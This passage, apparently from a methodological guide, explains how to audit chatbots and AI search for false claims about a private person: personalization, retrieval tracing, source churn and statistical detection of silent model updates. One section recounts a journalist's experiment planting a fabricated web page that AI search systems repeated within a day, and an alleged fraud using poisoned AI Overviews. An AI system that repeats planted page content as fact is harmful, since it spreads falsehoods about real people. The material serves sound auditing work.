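Personal data may not explain the whole difference. The stateless answers came through the API and the users' answers through the app, so hidden instructions and other layers also differed. A third set of answers, from new accounts in the app, would have separated the two effects. The study also tested recommendations, which ought to depend on the user. It did not test claims about named people, such as whether an accountant has a conviction, which should not depend on who asks.

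Recruiting 800 users is expensive, so the researchers also tried three ways of simulating them through the API:

- History: they put a randomly chosen conversation from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot logs, ahead of the question.
- Retrieval: they chose the WildChat conversation most relevant to the question.
- Profile: they gave the model an invented description of the user, such as a mayor who cares about public health.

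They judged the simulations by how varied the recommendations were. One of their measures was entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all recommendations that went to item i. For 100 answers with five items each, H is 1.61 if every answer lists the same five items and 6.21 if no item appears twice. The history and retrieval methods gave less varied recommendations than real users received. The profile method came closest but tended to give more variety than real users got. On one medical question, real users collectively received all four possible answers. Only the profile method produced a similar range, and it still gave the right answer more often than real users received it.

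Entropy measures only how varied the items are, so it is the same whether every user is told about Tesla or every user is told about Ford. A simulation can therefore match the variety in real users' answers without ever producing the false claim that a real client saw.

The simulations showed that context can bring out answers a stateless test misses. On 23% of 514 knowledge questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with a conversation history that it had not given in ten stateless runs. Some of this is chance, because an answer with a 10% chance of appearing in each run will be absent from all ten about a third of the time.

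### Choosing whose account to test

An auditor who wants to include the user's account has four main options:

| Design | Cost | Realism | Privacy | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accounts, with no history | Low | Resembles a new or logged-out user | No personal data | High, until the product changes |
| Sock-puppet accounts | Moderate, since each history takes work | Depends on the invented user | No real user's data | Moderate, since the product decides what to remember |
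| Volunteers' accounts | High | Real accounts, but the auditor's questions | Answers may reveal stored memories | Low, since the accounts keep changing |
| Donated conversations | Varies with recruitment and redaction | Real questions and answers | Most intrusive; may expose third parties | Very low; nobody can recreate the original conditions |

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to make ChatGPT remember opinions typical of Democratic voters in one sock-puppet account and of Republican voters in another, but found this difficult. ChatGPT stored nothing when they repeated the statements up to ten times. Discussion worked better, and ChatGPT saved the Democratic account's view on abortion after eight messages. It still had not saved the Republican account's opposition to diversity programmes after 20, so the researchers told it outright to remember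 it. As a result of this process, the two accounts differed in their chat histories as well as their opinions.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also tested custom instructions, which take a minute to write and let the auditor control the exact text. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border security to the user with Republican opinions, and electoral reform and clean energy to the one with Democratic opinions. Its choice of news stories showed no such pattern. The researchers asked most questions only once in each condition, so some differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

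Volunteers have accounts with real histories, but many drop out and some submit faulty records. Of the 1,606 people who began Wang, Ho and Koyejo's survey, half dropped out, some because they did not want to log in and others because the chatbot was slow. The researchers checked 50 of the links participants gave to their ChatGPT conversations. Fifteen did not work and three led to a different question. Of the remaining 32, four included earlier conversation that could have influenced the answer and one had the wrong content. Such errors matter more when the auditor is counting a claim that appears in only 3% of answers, so volunteers should supply the full conversation every time.

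Having volunteers ask the model about the accountant may also add the accountant's name, and perhaps the fraud claim, to their accounts' memories. Deleting each conversation afterwards reduces the risk, but volunteers should also check their stored memories. Answers from the same account are likely to be correlated, so recruiting more volunteers is usually better than having each one ask more often.

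Of these designs, only donated conversations can show what a client actually saw. They are a poor basis for estimating how often the fraud claim appears, because people seldom save answers without it. To estimate how often donors saw it, the auditor needs all their conversations about the accountant, including those without the claim.

### When the answer depends on who asks

The comparison of Mehmet and Oliver varied the person in the question, but an auditor can also keep the question fixed and vary the person asking it. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2024 by changing the user's name to study what they called first-person fairness. Abeliuk and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a name can trigger gender or racial stereotypes in a chatbot's conversational style.

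Abeliuk and colleagues' own method, situated interaction auditing, covers more than names. Users may also reveal who they are through a place, dialect or writing style, or by saying so, as in "I go to church". The auditor changes only that signal and keeps the rest of the request word for word the same. This is impossible for dialect, so those requests only have to mean the same thing. The signals should be ones that real users give, and the auditor should test them separately and in combination. Abeliuk and colleagues also advise choosing the outcome measures in advance.

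Researchers tested models with Chilean names associated with high or low social status. Each request began with the Spanish for "My name is" and asked for advice in one of nine areas. Most differences were small and not significant. In employment advice, GPT-4o mini used more positive language with high-status names (by 0.48 standard deviations), while Qwen-2.5 used more positive language with low-status names (by 0.37). A newer Qwen model showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers did not correct for testing so many combinations of topic, model and measure. They also used APIs, so the results may not hold in an app.

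Differences in tone would not make a statement about the accountant false. But Abeliuk and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kearney and colleagues in which models stated different facts depending on how users wrote. An auditor who suspects this can ask the same question about the accountant in two dialects and compare the rates of false statements.

Varying both the user and the person asked about can reveal differences that are lost in an average. Suppose a chatbot raises doubts about Mehmet in 8% of answers to users with Turkish names and 24% of answers to users with British names. If each group receives the same number of answers, the average is 16%, which is not the rate for either group.

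### When to test the complainant's account

What a clean account in the app shows is evidence of what people without a history see when they ask the same questions in that product, on that plan, and in that place and period. If the fraud claim appears there, the provider can't blame a user's memory or custom instructions. The result is strong evidence for an accountant who has to prove that the product shows the claim to ordinary users.

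The rate measured on a clean account can differ from the average over all users. Suppose 95% of users get the claim being audited in 1% of answers, while the other 5%, whose saved memories mention fraud or unpaid debts, get it in 20%. The average over all users is then 1.95%, nearly twice the 1% that a clean account would show.

Six hundred answers without the claim do not disprove a screenshot of it from a client's personalized account. The auditor has to test that account if the claim appears only there, if the complaint is about how the product treats a particular user, or if the provider argues that the user's stored information produced the answer.

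Before asking anything, the auditor should save the account's memories, custom instructions, settings and past conversations, because new questions can change what the product stores. The auditor then asks the same question repeatedly, alternating between memory on and memory off. Suppose a false claim appears in nine of 60 answers with memory on and one of 60 with it off. If memory made no difference and the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise less than 2% of the time. The stored text is therefore the likely cause, and reading it may show why the claim appears. In that case, fewer other people would be likely to receive the claim.

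Testing from the accountant's own account is a poor way to measure what clients see. The account may contain drafts of the complaint or a memory that the accountant is worried about a fraud rumour, and either could lead the chatbot to mention fraud. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's own account was suitable evidence for his data-protection complaint, but in a defamation case the account of the client who read the claim is usually more useful.

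## Answers that draw on web search

Many chatbots search the web before answering, and Google uses search results to generate its AI Overviews, so an answer about the accountant can change overnight when someone publishes a web page. When such a system produces the fraud claim, the auditor has to find out whether the claim came from a page or from the model.

### From the question to the cited answer

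Retrieval is the step in which a system searches the web, or another collection, and bases its answer on what it finds. For a question about the accountant, it typically works like this:

1. The system decides whether to search at all.
2. It rewrites the question as one or more search queries, such as "[name] accountant" and "[name] fraud".
3. A search engine returns a list of pages.
4. The system ranks the pages and adds text from some of them to the model's input.
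5. The model writes an answer, with links to pages as citations.

Whether a chatbot searches the web affects the count. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) found that 57.8% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, because it searched only for some questions. Suppose a chatbot searches the web for 42% of its answers about the accountant, and the fraud claim appears in 5% of those and 1.5% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.42 × 5% + 0.58 × 1.5%, or about 3%. An auditor who threw out the answers without citations would report 5%. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of research on how web pages get into AI answers, Martinez (2026) warns against throwing them out.

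Rewriting a question as search queries can turn a neutral question into a leading one. A client who asks "Can I trust [name]?" may get an answer based on a search for "[name] fraud", which favours pages containing an accusation. Google calls its version "query fan-out", and outsiders see little of it. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) reports that 108 of 179 responses from Gemini's API disclosed no search queries.

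The links under an answer are not a reliable record of what the model received. In 180 ChatGPT responses, Mehri and colleagues counted 604 cited pages and 1,481 separately listed search results, but only five of the cited pages were among those results. According to Google's documentation, its models "identify more supporting web pages" while generating a response. A cited page may therefore be one that the system found after the model wrote the claim. Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells measurements of AI citations, but this finding is unlikely to help it sell them.

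### Tracing a false claim

To trace a claim, the auditor opens every cited page, saves it and reads whatever it contains about the accountant.

| Origin of the false claim | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|
| A false page | The same claim about the accountant, for instance in a malicious blog post |
| A page about a namesake | A true report of another person's conviction |
| A correct page, misread | Related facts, such as the accountant's testimony at somebody else's fraud trial |
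| No cited source | Nothing from which a reader could infer a conviction |

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe a case of the first kind in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Hours before a boxing match in December 2025, an AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner over Anthony Joshua. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained the claim. An auditor who checked only one or two of the links could have concluded that the system had made up the result.

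*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) tested AI search systems on capital cities. The only wrong answer was an AI Overview that gave Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia, an error much like confusing two people with the same name. In another test, GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search, lacked recent information and reported that the boxer Ricky Hatton was still alive after his death. In his complaint against Google, James Keene says the Wikipedia page behind each AI Overview did not contain the false claim, which would make the claim either a misreading or an invention.

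The auditor should save the pages on the day of the answer, because an author may correct or delete them later. The auditor should also record each page's checksum, a short code calculated from the content that changes when the content does. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, used checksums to test whether changes to pages explained why AI search engines kept citing different ones. Most pages had stayed the same. If a page's checksum has changed since the answer, the absence of the claim today is very little evidence that it was absent then. Publication dates also matter, because a page that first appeared after the false answer cannot be its source. The page's author may even have copied the claim from a chatbot.

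If none of the cited pages contains the claim, the model may still have received it from a page that the answer didn't cite. The auditor can search the web for the claim, but can test this more directly by giving the model the saved pages through the API, with and without a suspect page. Suppose the fraud claim appears in 40 of 100 answers when the input includes one blog post and in none of 100 when it doesn't. Adding the post is then enough to produce the claim, at least through the API.

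### The hot-dog experiment

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a page could change what chatbots told people about him. He published a post on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Landymore in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*. Some of the answers mentioned that the post might be a joke, so Germain added a line denying that it was satire, which seemed to work.

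Landymore's report doesn't include the number of runs, so the experiment is good evidence of how quickly a page can reach users but not of how often it does. Germain had also picked a subject that nobody else had written about, and a private person is in much the same position. If only one page on the web links the accountant's name with fraud, a search for the two will probably find it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider planted a second page, a rival ranking with herself at the top, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain suggested in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that his BBC article had helped him by repeating the claim, even though it called the claim untrue. Several blog posts had also repeated it. If he is right, a news story about the accountant's complaint, or even a public denial, could make the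 false claim more likely to appear. The auditor should therefore publish nothing until all the answers have been collected, and should search regularly for new pages about the accountant.

Fraudsters may already use the technique. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player, according to Harrison Dupré's *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (2026). He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims.

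### How much the sources change

Researchers often compare two lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one answer cites pages 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another cites pages 3, 4 and 5, they share two of the five pages, so the similarity is 0.4. If both lists are the same length, a similarity of J means that a share 2J/(1 + J) of each list is also on the other. For a similarity of 0.35, that share is 52%, so about half of the sources change from one day to the next, rather than the roughly 65% that Schulte and colleagues infer.

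Researchers put 32 questions about subjects such as laptops and phone contracts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity over 45 days. The average similarity between the sources on consecutive days was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the subject. When they repeated the questions within 24 hours, it was between 0.32 and 0.43. The sources therefore changed no more from one day to the next than they did between repeats within 24 hours.

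The sources do seem to change over longer periods. Kirsten and colleagues sent the same queries to Google twice in 2025, about two months apart, and compared the pages in AI Overviews and in ordinary search results. Grossman and colleagues compared simultaneous searches for 100 queries in Austin and Newark, on phones and desktop computers.

| Difference between the two searches | Similarity of sources, AI Overviews | Similarity of sources, ordinary search | Measured by |
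|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.78 | Grossman and colleagues |
| City | 0.64 | 0.76 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Device | 0.55 | 0.69 | Grossman and colleagues |
| About two months | 0.18 | 0.45 | Kirsten and colleagues |

The fall from 0.66 to 0.18 is probably too large to be chance variation between runs, but its exact size means little because the two teams used different queries. Kirsten and colleagues also collected only one answer per query each time, so they could not measure how much the sources would have varied on a single day.

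Trivial edits to a query also change the results. Grossman and colleagues changed "what is" to "what's", abbreviated a word, or added or removed a question mark. They compared the results using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of each list. Overlap fell from 0.69 between identical queries to 0.49 after an edit for AI Overviews, and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary search. An auditor's list of wordings should therefore include the careless versions that people type.

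### Whether the claims change too

Two answers can cite different pages and still make the same claims. In Kirsten and colleagues' study, the answers covered much the same range of topics after two months, even though most of the pages behind the AI Overviews had changed. But answers that cover the same topics can still reach different conclusions. When the researchers repeated questions that called for a yes, a no or something in between, 9% to 27% of the answers changed category within five minutes, depending on the system, and the share was about the same after 24 hours. For example, an AI Overview stated that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later that it does. A model classified the answers, so some of the changes may be classification errors.

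The strongest evidence that an answer's text depends on its sources comes from Reddit Answers, a feature that summarises Reddit discussions. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) submitted 10,000 questions three times each, about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time, and 89.6% of those pairs of answers had almost identical text. When the posts differed, only one pair in 8,657 had almost identical text. The researchers conclude that nearly all the variation comes from retrieval. However, Reddit could have produced some of the matching pairs by showing a stored answer twice.

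Even so, a typical pair of answers scored 0.91 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same community. This score is a poor measure of whether answers agree on a single claim, because two long answers about an accountant can be very similar overall even if only one mentions a conviction.

Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, found a much weaker connection between sources and answers in ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 60,000 answers to 200 questions that called for a list, such as the best board games. Answers that shared more source websites were only slightly more alike. Even when two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query and cited the same websites, their lists had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.82, where identical lists score 1. The visible sources are incomplete, which may explain part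 of the difference from the Reddit result.

For a false claim about a person, the number of pages that contain it probably matters more than how fast the sources change. If dozens of pages repeat the claim, it will still be among the sources after half of them are replaced. If only one blog post contains it, the claim will be among the sources only when that post is. Suppose the chatbot retrieves the post in 10% of runs and repeats the claim in 30% of those. The false-statement rate is then 3%, and nearly all the false answers should come from runs that used the post.

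### Spreading the runs over days and places

The auditor can cover these sources of variation by testing every combination of them. For the accountant, 20 wordings on five days from three locations, with two runs of each combination, make 600 runs. The second run is necessary to distinguish a system that picks different sources every time from one whose sources change daily. Mehri and colleagues prove, for a simple model of citations, that one run per day cannot distinguish the two over any number of days.

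To estimate how much each factor contributes, the auditor can look at pairs of answers and count how often both contain the fraud claim. If the rate is 3% and two answers have nothing in common, both will contain it in 0.03², or 0.09%, of pairs. Any excess among pairs that share only a wording is the variance due to wording, and the same goes for days and locations. The results might look like this:

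| What the two answers share | Pairs in which both contain the claim | Excess over 0.09% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09% | – |
| Wording only | 0.49% | 0.40% |
| Day only | 0.19% | 0.10% |
| Location only | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| All three | 0.67% | 0.58% |

The total variance of a single answer is 0.03 × 0.97, or 2.91%. Wording, day and location by themselves account for 0.51 points of it, and their combinations for another 0.07. The remaining 2.33 points are variation between runs under identical conditions. If W, D, L and R are the variances due to wordings, days, locations and runs, and we ignore the small combined effects, the variance of the estimated rate is:

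variance ≈ W/20 + D/5 + L/3 + R/600

Days add as much to this total as wordings do. The variance between days is only a quarter of the variance between wordings, but the audit covers only five days, compared with 20 wordings. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. If the auditor had done all 600 runs in one day, it would have been 3.6 points, but the auditor would have calculated a figure below 2 points, because data from a single day contain no information about differences between days.

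Adding wordings doesn't solve that problem. In a simulation by Mehri and colleagues, 95% intervals that allowed for variation between questions but not between days contained the true value 76% of the time with 25 questions and 16% of the time with 1,600. An auditor who calculates an interval by resampling should therefore resample days as well as wordings.

Eighteen false answers are too few to fill in such a table reliably, because one or two coincidences would change it. To get better estimates, the auditor can pool several similar claims or use a mixed model with terms for wording, day and location. If the rate jumps because a new page has appeared, as Germain's did, neither method helps, and the auditor should report the periods before and after the page separately.

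Location usually matters less than wording. Kirsten and colleagues found only minor differences between the United States and Germany. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found a small average difference between the two countries, but the difference was substantial on at least one system for about one question in six. An accountant's clients are mostly local, so one of the locations tested should be the accountant's own city.

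### Why eight runs are too few

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question per day for monitoring how often a brand appears in answers, and at least eight for monitoring sources, because the standard error then falls below ten percentage points. That threshold is reasonable for a brand that appears in half of all answers. But for a claim that appears in 3% of answers, three runs would meet it, and there would be a 91% chance that the claim appeared in none of them.

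Eight independent runs would still miss it 78% of the time, and eight clean answers are compatible with a rate as high as 31%. Martinez notes that the advice comes from a small set of Swiss questions, each repeated no more than ten times. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs can be too few even to rank items. When two items were almost equally likely to come first in an answer, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time.

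Eight runs per wording can still be sensible in an audit with many wordings, such as 75 wordings for 600 answers.

### The page's error or the provider's

Suppose the auditor traces the 18 false answers and finds that 11 repeat a blog post, four rely on a report about a namesake, one misstates an article, and two have no source. The provider can reasonably blame the blogger for inventing the claim in the first 11, but it cannot blame the people who wrote the report and the article, since neither contains a false claim about the accountant.

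If the blogger deletes the post and no copies exist, the rate of false answers should fall from 3% to about 1.2%, because the other seven false answers don't depend on the post. The auditor can check this by repeating the same questions after the deletion. If the post's version of the claim still appears, the search index may still hold the old page, or the model may have learned the claim in training, and only the provider can address either problem.

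The provider is also partly responsible for the 11 answers that repeat the post, because its system selected that page and the model presented the accusation to the client. The provider is more responsible if the answer states the conviction as a fact than if it attributes the claim to a blog. It is more responsible still if the accountant had already told it that the post was false.

The auditor can strengthen the case by running an ordinary search for the same words and noting where the post ranks. In Kirsten and colleagues' study, an average of 27% of the websites that an AI Overview drew on were not among the first 100 ordinary results. Hardly any client would scroll that far, so if the blog post is also outside the first 100, the accusation reached clients mainly because the provider's system selected it.

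## Unannounced changes to the model

The chatbot's answers can change because the provider has altered the system, even if every web page about the accountant stays the same. Providers announce only some of these changes. An unannounced change during an audit can leave the auditor with a single percentage that combines results from two different systems.

### What can change under the same name

The product name can stay the same while any of these parts changes:

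- Weights: these are the numbers a model learns in training, and a provider can put a newly trained model under an old name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the API name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months.
- Numerical precision: storing the weights with fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run but shifts its scores slightly. Of seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall checked, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.
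- Hidden instructions: on 16 April 2026 Anthropic told its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep most final responses to 100 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later.
- Reasoning time: on 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on each answer in ChatGPT, in one setting by accident. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain this in an entry dated 4 February.
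- Routing: in March 2026 OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. An auditor who sends hundreds of questions from one account could trigger a switch like this without noticing.
- Filters: a provider can block a name, as OpenAI did with Brian Hood's, without touching the model.
- Search settings: a provider can change when the system searches, which search engine it uses or how many pages reach the model.

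A change may affect only some users. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code and related products in March and April 2026, and each affected a different share of the traffic. The company at first had trouble telling users' complaints from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. An outsider's failure to notice a change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, since even a provider can miss the effects of changes to its own product.

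### What a dated model name guarantees

An auditor can often use an API to request a snapshot, a fixed version of a model with a name such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind such a name will not change. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and Anthropic acknowledges that updates to them occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

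A model name without a date may or may not refer to a fixed version. The name "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. The auditor has to check the documentation for each name.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers, all of which offered versioned model names. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its published safety tests. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

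OpenAI's API name "chat-latest" points to the Instant model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *chat-latest* page lists no fixed snapshot. OpenAI moved the name to a newer version on 7 October 2026, and its *Changelog* records another move on 24 November. An audit that used "chat-latest" throughout October and November would have tested three versions under one name.

### Comparing full answers

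To detect a change, the auditor sends the same questions in two periods and tests whether both sets of answers come from the same distribution. The auditor calculates how much the two sets differ, then uses a permutation test to check whether that difference is unusually large. This involves pooling both periods' answers to each question, splitting them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculating the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. If only five of the random splits differ at least as much as the real periods did, the p-value is 0.5%.

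A small p-value shows that something affecting the answers has changed, but not what changed or whether the fraud claim has become more or less common.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this kind of test to whole answers from language models. They used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia text, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each source. They scored the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. If S is the average similarity between pairs of answers, the test statistic is:

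difference = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

If the model has not changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, so the result is close to zero.

In simulations, the test typically detected reduced precision or a hidden watermark 77% of the time. It also detected further training on computer code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. An auditor can therefore detect a general change in the weights with questions that aren't about the person the audit concerns.

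Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, addresses where companies offer a model through an API, that served versions of Meta's Llama. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta publishes. Each test cost less than a dollar. The weights of most leading chatbots are secret, so auditors of those chatbots can only compare current answers with earlier ones.

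The test has two weaknesses when used to audit false statements. One extra word at the start of an answer moves every later token out of position, so a harmless change of style can look large. And if the share of answers containing the fraud claim fell from 3% to 1%, the average similarity would hardly change.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, usually as logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to build a much cheaper test. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. Batching makes these figures fluctuate, so they repeat the request and average the results. The statistic is the average gap between the two periods:

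S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test gives the p-value.

At GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint every hour for a year costs about $0.14, compared with $146 for the full-answer test. The cheaper test is also more sensitive. On a set of mostly small changes to five models, it scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the full-answer test. Guessing would give 50%.

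Its main limitation is that most APIs don't return these probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned them. The test also looks only at the first token, so it can miss changes that affect how an answer continues or ends. Providers can also obstruct the test. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter.

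The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour. The project ran for more than four months, but they monitored the average endpoint for only about 12 weeks. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year across all the endpoints. They flagged a change only if the statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed many small changes.

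All but three of the suspected changes affected models with published weights, where users might have expected the most stability. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the 37 remain suspected.

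### Using near-ties between tokens

In February 2026 some of the same researchers published *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues), which describes a cheap test that needs only the output text. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first word. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change in the scores can decide such a tie. Two tokens with equal scores each appear half the time. Raising one score by 0.05 increases that token's share to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at a temperature of 0.01.

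To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each at every later check. The statistic is the total variation distance, averaged over the prompts:

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answers that began with token i in the baseline and in the later check. If the baseline answers split evenly between two tokens and the later answers all begin with one of them, the distance is 0.5.

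Hourly checks for a year would cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1 prices. The test did almost as well as tracking probabilities, and the best other text-only method cost about 30 times as much. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They could not use the method on two others because the provider hid the start of the model's reasoning. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so an auditor usually has to find new ones after a change.

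In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues detected eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The company did disclose this change, but a customer who never read the changelog could not have learned of it from the model's name.

### Why these tests may fail on an app

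Apps don't give auditors the control the two cheaper tests require. An auditor can't see token probabilities or set the temperature, and a chatbot may answer "x" with a paragraph instead of one token. The full-answer test needs only text, so it is the easiest to adapt. At the pace Wang and colleagues set themselves in the app, collecting the 250 answers for this test would take five hours.

A few manual checks are not enough to detect unannounced changes reliably. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tested Claude models through the web interface, where they could record only the displayed model name and the time. One model wrote a database function that passed every test, but the next day its code failed a test. They suggest that the provider had silently changed the infrastructure. However, they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance is at least as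 plausible an explanation. A model that succeeds 80% of the time will pass three runs in a row about half the time.

An auditor also cannot test the API and assume the result holds for the app. Anthropic's changes in March and April 2026 affected its products but not its API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, so an auditor testing the API that day could have found no change. The difference between the API and the app can also be larger than the difference between model versions. The 19-point gap that Wang and colleagues found between the two for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande was more than twice the nine-point difference between two model versions tested through the API.

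### Reference questions and mixed order

The auditor can check for silent changes during the audit by repeating a fixed set of reference questions. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe an automated version for APIs. Every few hours, their system sends 800 short requests from a fixed list of prompts and uses a permutation test to compare the answers with a baseline. It accumulates evidence across checks, similar to Wald's sequential test, so that repeated checks don't keep adding false alarms. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and takes the latest answers as the new baseline.

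In trials on models that the researchers controlled, the system detected changes to the model, version, numerical precision or software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

For the accountant's audit, 25 reference questions might be enough, with ten answers to each in every batch. Most should be questions like "Name a composer", which have several acceptable short answers and need no web search, so that the auditor doesn't mistake new web pages for a new model. A few should ask about the accountant and about other people, because a filter on one name would not affect answers about composers. The auditor runs two batches on the first day, to learn how much the answers vary when the model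 has apparently not changed, and then one batch each day.

The auditor should also mix the order of the main questions. If the auditor tests ten wordings in the first week and the other ten in the second, a change to the model between the weeks will look like a difference between wordings. If every day's runs include all 20 wordings, the data from before and after the change will still be comparable. The same applies to names, products and accounts.

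A short collection period makes a change during the audit less likely. If changes occur at random at a rate of 0.86 a year, an endpoint has about a 1% chance of changing during a five-day audit and a 35% chance during a six-month one. Apps may change much more often. OpenAI's release notes record four updates to ChatGPT's Instant models in less than eight weeks, on 22 January, 10 February, 3 March and 16 March 2026. For a system that searches the web, five days is a reasonable compromise between limiting this risk and sampling several days.

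### When the system changes halfway

If the reference questions reveal a change, the auditor should keep all the answers but not pool those from before the change with those from after it. Suppose the fraud claim appears in 15 of the 360 runs before the change and in three of the 240 runs after it. The rates are 4.2% before and 1.3% after. Pooling the runs would give 18 in 600, or 3%, which is not the rate for either version.

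The auditor can date the change only to the interval between the last batch that matched the baseline and the first that did not. Runs inside that interval belong in a separate category. If the legal question is about the current product, the auditor should keep collecting answers from the new version until the estimate of its rate is precise enough. If the question is about what clients saw last month, the earlier answers matter more, and the auditor may have no way to collect more of them.

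Sometimes a deployed model has no stable version. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system detected a change almost every time it checked one model hosted by DeepInfra, perhaps because requests went to machines with different configurations. The auditor can then only spread the runs over many times of day and report the average rate for the period.

### Whether a correction worked

The accountant now sends the provider a letter about the fraud claim. A month later, the auditor repeats the original 600 runs with the same 20 wordings and finds the claim in six answers (1%) instead of 18 (3%). If all the answers were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). But if clustering makes each set of 600 equivalent to only about 88 independent answers, the p-value is about 0.34, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

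The larger figure would be appropriate if the auditor had drawn 20 new wordings for the second round, because the new ones might simply have been less likely to produce the claim. Using the same wordings removes that explanation. The results might look like this:

| Wording | False answers before the letter (of 30) | False answers after it (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
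| D | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 |
| Each of the other 15 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor can run a permutation test separately within each wording. For wording A, the auditor shuffles all 60 answers and randomly splits them into "before" and "after" groups, then does the same for the other wordings and adds up the results. Random splitting produces a total at least as uneven as 18 to 6 only about 1.3% of the time. Comparing answers within each wording recovers nearly all the statistical power that clustering seemed to remove.

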